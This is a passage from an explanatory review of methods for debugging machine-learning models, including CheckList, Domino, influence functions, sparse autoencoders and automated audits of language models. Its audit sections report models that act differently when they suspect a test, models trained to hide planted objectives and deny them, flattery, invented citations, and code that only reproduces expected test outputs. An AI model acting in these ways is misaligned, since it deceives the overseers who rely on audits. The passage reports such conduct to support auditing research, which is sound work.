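Networks process examples in batches, and a subtler bug mixes information between the examples in a batch. To find it, the programmer defines the loss as the output for one example and computes its gradient with respect to every input in the batch. The gradient should be zero for all the other examples. During training, jbetker plots the size of the gradients and the weights, because spikes in the gradients often appear before training breaks down.

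The grass detector would pass all of these checks, so finding its fault requires a stress test. Its loss starts at the right value, it can memorise a batch, it easily beats the baseline, and its inputs look correct.

### Slices, shifted data and paired inputs

The simplest stress test uses data that the developer already has. A slice is a subset of the data that shares some property, and measuring accuracy on each slice can reveal a weakness that is not visible in the average. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not and marked with which of eight demographic groups they mention. BERT classified 92.6% of the comments correctly overall, but only 59.0% in the worst of the 16 combinations of demographic group and toxicity label.

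A tester can also use data from a different source, or build data on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS, the test of shared words mentioned above, contains pairs such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge", where the words are the same but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT was right on roughly 84% of ordinary pairs and on 52.4% of the pairs in HANS, where guessing gives 50%. A drop like this is consistent with the model using the suspected shortcut but doesn't prove that it does, because the new sentences may be unusual in other ways.

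Paired inputs give better evidence about the cause, because the two versions differ in only one respect. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model short passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, with error rates of 4.0% and 60.5%. A general weakness with negation would have produced similar error rates in both directions.

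The three methods also need different data. Slices require someone to have recorded the property that defines them, and shifted data usually require new labels. Paired inputs can work without labels, because a tester can check that the model gives both inputs the same answer without knowing which answer is correct.

### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to make such tests systematic for language. Their method, CheckList, uses a table whose rows are abilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

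- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a model should not call negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make it more positive.

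The tester tries to fill every cell, and so thinks of tests they would otherwise miss. Templates then multiply the examples. The template "I [negation] [verb] the [noun]" gives 1,000 sentences from five negations, ten verbs and 20 nouns. A language model can suggest words for the gaps.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates for some of the tests.

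| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a place name should not change the answer | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Adding a negative phrase should not raise the score | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
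| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |

These figures reveal faults that the usual scores had hidden. BERT was right on 92.7% of the ordinary film reviews and on 91.5% of those that contained a negation. Reviews probably contain enough other clues that a model can usually get the answer right without handling the negation. The weakness showed only in the simple sentences, which have no other clues. The figures don't estimate how often customers got wrong answers, because few real messages look like the templates. The services have also changed since they were tested.

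Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test, not that they are fair.

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's service to a five-hour session to find out whether CheckList helps people who already test carefully. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and years of customers' bug reports. In the session, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many faults it hadn't known about. The session had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to CheckList rather than to five hours of concentrated testing.

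A second study included a comparison group. Eighteen people with some experience of language models spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no guidance, six had the list of abilities, and six had the list and the templates. People in these groups found an average of 2.2, 5.5 and 6.2 faults, respectively, that they rated as worth fixing, so most of the gain came from the list. Templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but with six people in each group, the extra 0.7 faults is too small a difference to mean much. When a person who had written none of the tests rated the severity of the faults again, the overall results were nearly identical.

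*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's input changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, to test large language models.

### Letting a program find the weak slices

A developer cannot measure accuracy on a slice that nobody has thought of or labelled. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition. Such models often make errors on patients without a drain, who may still be waiting for treatment. If the hospital's records don't mention drains, nobody can pick out those patients and test the model on them separately.

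Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino to find such slices automatically, in three steps:

1. CLIP, or a similar network, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do phrases that describe them.
2. A clustering method groups the images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions. Images end up together if they show similar things and the model makes similar mistakes on them.
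3. The program compares each cluster with the embeddings of many phrases and returns the closest ones as a description.

The researchers tested Domino on cases where they already knew the answer. They took data sets with detailed labels, chose a slice, and trained models to do badly on it by making the slice rare in the training data, creating a misleading correlation, or giving some of its examples wrong labels. They built 1,235 such cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

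So Domino missed nearly two thirds of the weak slices, even though every case contained one. Some of its other suggestions may have been real weaknesses that nobody had planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore included simulated models whose remaining errors were random, so that there were probably no other weaknesses to find.

A search can also return slices on which the model isn't weak. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images, with no pattern to its errors, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 images. By chance, about 11 of the groups will contain six or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 30%. The ICLR organisers' open questions included this problem of how to make sure that debugging tools find "true" errors. The best check is to write down what the images in the group have in common and measure accuracy on new images that fit the description.

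In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 participants each looked at groups of images that an object detector had got wrong and described where they thought it did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a newer method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. The researchers then collected up to 40 images matching each of the 180 descriptions and measured the detector's accuracy on them.

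People's descriptions were correct more often with Domino or PlaneSpot than with random errors, but some were still wrong. Different people often described the same slice differently. The number of images in a slice that fitted a description did not predict whether it was correct, although earlier studies had used this kind of consistency as a sign of quality.

Consistency within a slice can mislead. Suppose a slice contains 20 stop signs that the detector missed, all in snow. The detector could still be right 98% of the time in snow, if the data contain 1,000 snowy stop signs and it found the other 980. Someone who looks only at the slice cannot know this, because it contains only failures.

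### Checking that the model uses the pattern

A model may not use a pattern even if the pattern is really in the data. UNMASK, the program that Ravuru and Srivastava built for text classifiers, tests separately whether the model uses it. They applied UNMASK to MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task with the misleading negation words.

UNMASK has a language model read training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns, such as the word "never" in the second sentence. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so UNMASK can check the whole data set for it. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data, after correcting for the number of patterns tried. This guards against groups that arise by chance, like the one described above.

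The program then checks whether the classifier gives the usual label too often on examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. If so, another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences are related. If the classifier's probability for the usual label clearly drops, UNMASK concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

Ten patterns in MultiNLI passed the statistical checks. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest was a first sentence with "always" or "every" followed by a second with "never" or "no". This pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither model relied on it, so a developer who saw only the statistics would have wrongly reported it as a shortcut the models used.

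Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts. Words like "wonderful" predict a positive label there because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. If someone rewrites a review without such a word but keeps it positive, a sound classifier should barely change its answer. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 patterns in the reviews, and UNMASK reported none of them as a shortcut.

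The method finds only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. On CivilComments it recovered six of the eight demographic groups without access to their labels but missed "male" and "female". Rewriting an example to remove a pattern can also change other things. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, six no longer had the original label. Where several patterns occurred together, the program usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit.

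### What developers do in practice

Few of these methods had reached the people who build models when Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for their 2023 study. Each practitioner had at least three years' experience in industry or a public organisation. The researchers described an image classifier, supposedly left behind by an intern, that tells blind people which room they are in, and asked the practitioners whether it was ready to use.

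The scenario contained planted faults. The training photographs came from the web and showed bright, expensive rooms, while users would take pictures of ordinary homes with ordinary cameras. Some objects, such as televisions, appeared in only one kind of room. The participants saw the test accuracy, a table showing which rooms the classifier mistook for which others, and some example images.

Most participants started with the confusion table and tried to explain the most common errors. Only two of the experienced participants mentioned that the training photographs differed from the users' own. About three quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed looking for hidden faults only when the interviewers asked. One participant said that when a model is 99.9% accurate, they no longer check which parts of the image it relies on.

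Participants also tended to act on a guess without testing it. They would suspect a cause, change the data or the settings, retrain, and see whether the score went up. Only three described a direct test, such as covering part of an image to see whether the answer changed. Retraining is slower than a direct test, and a higher score doesn't show that the guess was right, since the change may have helped for another reason.

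The participants hardly mentioned any tools from debugging research, apart from methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of awareness, and none of the participants had been taught a process for handling failures. People may be more thorough with their own models than in an hour's conversation about an imaginary one. The interviews also took place before language models were widely used as assistants in this kind of work.

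### Automated audits of language models

Short templates cannot cover the long conversations and tool use that a chat assistant is capable of, so developers have begun to use one language model to test another. Petri, a tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short written instruction, such as to check whether a model will hide a mistake from its user. An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then reads the whole conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception and flattery.

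In Anthropic's first trial, some models tried to report a company's wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes even when the scenario made clear that the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The harmless version serves the same purpose as the gift card in the car-wash questions. Without it, the reports might have looked like a considered response to harm. Because some models also reported harmless acts, the reports look more like a reaction to a familiar kind of story.

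A later Anthropic tool, Bloom, takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to estimate how often that behaviour occurs. Its developers compared the judge model's scores with scores from people who read the same conversations. They also checked that the tool could distinguish ordinary models from models trained to misbehave. Both checks are needed because a judge model can make systematic errors, as the training judge did in the experiments with medical rubrics.

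A model can pass such an audit and still fail many times in use. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent scenarios, its true failure rate on scenarios of that kind could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. The audit gives no bound on the failure rate for other kinds of scenario. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update gave good results partly because none of them measured sycophancy. An auditor model can generate more cases than a person has time to write, but it is likely to miss those that neither it nor the person who wrote its instructions would come up with.

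A language model may also notice that it is in a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, sometimes said during such tests that it thought it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 80% of an audit's conversations, the audit will measure a failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the rate in use. More realistic scenarios would narrow the gap, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

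## Can a fault be traced to the training data or to the network's internals?

Behavioural tests can show that a model has a fault and which inputs trigger it, but not where the fault came from. The developer who trained the model can sometimes find out from the training records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation, into why the company's models kept mentioning goblins.

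### The goblins in the GPT-5 models

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming at the time, but use of the words rose more with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

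ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. One, called Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response in the other settings. If the model had picked up the habit from internet text, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities. The model was instructed to use playful language in the Nerdy setting, which explained part of the habit but not why it grew from one release to the next.

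OpenAI suspected that the fault came from training. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare the rewards given during reinforcement learning to responses with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", task by task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

That did not explain the goblins in other settings, because OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common, some of the model's responses became examples for later training, and the next model learned the words from those examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously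 many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

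This is OpenAI's own account, and nobody outside the company can check the rewards or the training data. The comparison of rewards is good evidence that responses with goblins scored higher, but those responses may also have been more playful in other ways, which may be what earned the reward. The clearest test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

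The investigators also had an unusual advantage in that they could search for the word "goblin". A developer whose network has learned to detect grass has no such word to search for, and may not suspect that grass is the cause.

### Which parts of the input mattered?

Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map. If the map for a cow photograph is bright over the grass and dark over the cow, a developer has reason to suspect that the network identifies cows by the grass around them.

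The simplest method uses a gradient, here the rate at which the score F for the chosen class changes with each pixel xᵢ:

|∂F/∂xᵢ|.

The gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose F rises with a pixel's value until that value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the pixel's value is 2, a small change to it has no effect, so the gradient is 0, but setting the pixel to 0 would lower F from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over every step between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the total change in the pixel. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the steps and 0 for the other half, so the pixel gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is its whole effect. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

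In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers to see which ones such maps would expose. They first put every bird in a training set on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network told sky from forest in 97% of pictures that contained no animal, so it had clearly learned the background. They then compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. On their similarity scale, a perfect match scores 1 and random noise scores almost 0. Most methods scored between 0.4 and 0.7, though two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient standard, but it adjusted the ideal map to each method's own response to the background alone, so it partly compared each method with itself.

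The maps were much less useful for other faults. When Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the right label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. They also replaced the weights in a network's later layers with random ones, as a bug in the code might. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, so a developer could not use them to detect the change. Maps also looked plausible when a network received kinds of images it had not been trained on.

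Even a correct heat map helps only if people act on it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to play testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures along with each model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the models.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
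|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because of its wrong predictions rather than the maps. They were less sure about the model that had learned the background. Most noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as that of the sound model. This is discouraging for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a model with a shortcut gives correct predictions on familiar data and the map may be the only warning. Adebayo and colleagues point out that most people can judge a dog's breed for themselves, and that they might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar subject.

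### Which training examples were responsible?

A heat map shows which parts of a picture the network relied on, but not which training pictures led the network to rely on them. The direct way to find those training pictures is to remove one, train the network again and compare the results. Doing this for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Let z be a training example, z′ the example whose output we want to explain, and n the number of training examples. Removing z changes the loss on z′ by approximately

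(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the training example z was pulling on the weights. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, describes how strongly the whole training set holds the weights in place. Multiplying by the inverse of H turns the removal of z's pull into a predicted change in the weights, which is small for weights that the other examples hold firmly. The gradient ∇L(z′) then converts that change into a change in the loss on z′. If the result is negative, removing z would lower the loss, so z was making the network worse on z′.

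For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w for every input. We train it with squared error on 100 numbers whose average is 10, so the best w is 10. One of the numbers is 110, a typing error. Its gradient is 2 × (10 − 110) = −200, and H is 2, so the formula predicts that removing this number would change w by −200/2/100 = −1. The actual change is −1.01. For a new example whose correct answer is 0, the formula predicts that the removal would reduce the loss by 20, and the actual reduction is 19.2.

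For a neural network, the Hessian H has a row and a column for every weight. The small Inception network that memorised random labels had 1.6 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 2.6 trillion entries, and the calculation requires inverting it. Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest ignores H and measures only how similar the two gradients are. K-FAC is more faithful and approximates each layer's part of H separately, using two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied a method of this kind to models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million.

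Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use heat maps to show how much each pixel of a training image contributes to that image's influence on a particular prediction. If a training image contains both a person and a dog, the map highlights the person when the network is classifying a person and the dog when it is classifying a dog. Bacha and George report that they checked the maps by masking training images and retraining, and that the maps revealed shortcuts that ordinary attribution had missed.

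### How accurate are influence functions?

The worked example was easy because training had found the exact minimum of the loss, as the formula assumes. Developers rarely train a large network that far. The effect of removing one example can also be smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. And a fault may come from many similar examples. If a thousand training responses contain "goblin", removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although removing them all might fix the fault.

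In early tests on language models, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). They attributed this to errors in the approximation, training that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) also reports that influence functions are comparatively inaccurate in models with very many parameters, and proposes a correction.

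*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of attribution methods. Earlier studies of language models checked whether the highest-ranked training examples seemed relevant, but Sindlinger and colleagues first established which examples were the right ones. They chose a property, such as the use of words like "himself" in "the boy hurt himself", and trained one model on all the data and another on the data with every sentence that had the property removed. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

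The models were of the GPT-2 type, and the largest was trained on 5.6 billion tokens, or pieces of words. On sentences with words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, removing the relevant training data lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then looked at the ten highest-ranked training sentences for each test sentence. With the best approximation, up to 86% of these training sentences had the target property for constructions like "there are few cars", up to 51% for words like "anymore", and up to 30% for words like "himself".

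Many of the other sentences were more loosely related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But a simple keyword search found sentences with words like "himself" every time, so it did better on that property than the method that needed far more computation.

Influence functions were also weak at tracing facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one half. It is less clear here which sentences the method should find, because removing those that mentioned both halves lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Sindlinger and colleagues restricted the test to the 261 facts that the full model knew and the model trained without those sentences did not. They trained each model only once, so some of those differences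 may be due to chance.

These models are tiny by current standards, and there is less evidence on larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025) used influence functions on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and that the 500 most influential documents included support for a fact in only 30–55% of cases. Larger models also seem to draw on more abstract similarities, which would make keyword search a less useful substitute for influence functions.

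Checking an influence score directly takes a lot of computation, even for a small model. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test on the smallest GPT-2 with a training set of just 1,024 sequences. The researchers trained the model once on the full set and 50 more times, each time leaving out a different sequence. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out the noise, which took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

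*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a way to avoid the noise. If the initial weights and the order of the data are fixed, each example has a definite effect on that training run, and for some training procedures a program can calculate the first-order part of this effect exactly. The researchers check the predictions by retraining from a saved state with the data in the same order. They found that whether the predictions were valid depended on the training recipe, because the calculation works only if small changes to the data produce smooth changes in the result. Someone who wants to trace faults this way may therefore have to plan for it before training starts.

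### Reading features inside the network

A third approach is to examine what the network computes between input and output. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because the network packs more features into them than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. It is a small network that turns the list of activations x into a much longer list a, and then rebuilds x from it:

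a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are weights. The SAE is trained to make x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all the entries of a at zero. Each entry, which researchers call a feature, then tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as text about dogs. To label a feature, researchers show a language model some phrases that activate it and some that don't, and ask what the activating phrases have in common.

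In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to debug training data. They studied the example prompts and responses that developers had used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. They passed 10,000 of these examples through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has 65,536 features, and recorded which features each text activated. Then they looked for pairs of features that often occurred together although their labels were unrelated.

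Their measure of association compares how often two features occur together, p(i, j), with how often they would by chance:

ln[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j)).

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 for features that occur independently and 1 for features that always occur together. If two features each occur in 1% of the texts and occur together in 0.5%, the value is 0.74.

The search found that mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt correlated with a feature for "hope" in the response, because many maths answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues also asked a language model to look for correlations in the data, but it did not find this one. They then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu-3 had learned to write the sentence. It had, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and the behaviour partly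 carried over to programming questions with the same structure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning, never wrote the sentence.

Tulu-3's developers had told the model that generated these answers to use that format, so the sentence was in the data by design. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to repeat it. The new prompts are good evidence about what triggers the sentence. The comparison with Llama suggests it came from the fine-tuning data, but nobody retrained Tulu-3 without those examples to confirm this.

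### Finding shortcuts in a vision model

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, searched for shortcuts in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activations of one layer, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce part of the layers' computation. Its weights therefore show how strongly a feature in one layer promotes a feature in a later one, regardless of the image.

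To find shortcuts for a class, Chen and colleagues take the feature that contributes most to the network's score for that class and look for earlier features that strongly promote it. They then check how often those earlier features occur in pictures of the class from three collections. They flag a feature as a possible shortcut if it strongly promotes the class but seldom appears in those pictures. For a network trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds. Earlier work had already found both, so these examples show that the method can work, but not how often the features it flags are real shortcuts.

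The researchers tested whether the network uses the features they call important. They replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average values, so that those features no longer carried information about the particular image. CLIP's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing ten random features did not lower it.

The researchers also tried this on Waterbirds, where a CLIP-based classifier correctly classified only 48% of waterbirds on land. Neutralising the features associated with backgrounds raised this to 71%, while neutralising the same number of random features lowered it to 22%. An SAE used in the same way reached 53%. These results confirm that the features affect the answers. However, the researchers found the background features by comparing images with land and water backgrounds, not through an automatic search, so they already knew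 what the shortcut was. They report accuracy for only one other of the four groups, landbirds on land, where it fell from 98% to 95%.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

Other researchers became more sceptical about SAEs in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the original activations. The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

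Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in conditions where they might be expected to have an advantage, such as scarce data, wrong labels and covariate shift. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

A readable label is also weak evidence that a network uses a feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, SAE features from language models with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so the labels must partly reflect patterns in the text. Guided backpropagation had the same weakness, since its heat maps barely changed when Adebayo and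 colleagues randomized the weights in the later layers.

These results are compatible with the Tulu-3 case, and Smith and Neel Nanda worked on both studies. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Such examples exist for harmful prompts, so training a probe directly makes sense. Nobody had labelled examples of "I hope it is correct", because nobody knew to look for it, and a list of 65,536 features can suggest things that a developer would not think of. Random weights also matter less here, because Jiang and colleagues used the SAE to describe text and then tested Tulu-3 itself. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team has since moved from trying to understand networks completely to methods that it can test on concrete tasks.

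### Audits of models with a planted fault

When researchers investigate a natural fault, they can't be sure they have found the real cause. One solution is to plant a fault and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In "Auditing language models for hidden objectives", Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A test like this is hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again, and four teams are too few to compare many tools.

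Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor instead of people, and tested 14 behaviours instead of a single fault. These included flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again by two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

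| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

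The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. In each of the top three, a separate language model wrote the varied prompts. When the auditor had to write them itself, it succeeded only about 35% of the time with the same techniques, no better than with ordinary chat.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, these tools made the auditor slightly less successful. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model. In their best case, they helped the auditor find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but with each of three other tools it found the bias in 14 or 15.

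Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model had learned to write programs that only reproduce the expected test results. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these.

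An auditor can also fail because there is little to find. In the benchmark's own tests, every Llama model showed its planted behaviour more than the original model did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a stricter check. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The comparison with Qwen3-14B suggests that the 13 were the smaller versions based on Qwen, so the main results for Llama may be less affected.

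Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that developed over months of ordinary training could be spread more widely.

### Testing an explanation by changing its cause

Natural faults can still be used to test an explanation if it predicts what would remove them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automatic system that runs such tests. It collects a model's responses to real users' prompts, picks out an unexpected behaviour and proposes possible causes. It then edits the prompt to remove each proposed cause and counts how often the behaviour still occurs in 30 new responses.

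In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program that contained a function called randomNum, with two inputs named max and min. The function multiplied a random fraction by max, rounded the result down and added min, so with max set to 10 and min set to 2 it returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the system renamed the inputs a and b and changed nothing else, the error occurred in one of 30 responses, so the original names had led the model to misread the arithmetic.

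Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test whether tools that read activations help explain behaviour. They gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor used either the conversation alone or also an SAE or one of two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

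The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The test excluded any tool that alters the prompt or the activations, since using one would amount to running the experiment. This makes the comparison fair but limits its practical relevance, because a full investigation costs one or two dollars and a developer with access to the model would simply try the edit.

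The studies in this field differ in what they changed to check an explanation, and each kind of change supports a different conclusion.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Words in the prompt | Why training made the model sensitive to those words |
| Jiang and colleagues | The structure of new prompts | Whether removing the suspect training examples ends the habit |
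| Chen and colleagues | Features inside the network | Whether the shortcuts found automatically, such as graffiti, affect predictions |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | The training data, followed by retraining | Whether removing the examples ranked highest has the predicted effect |
| OpenAI | The personality setting, the reward and the training data | How much each change contributed |

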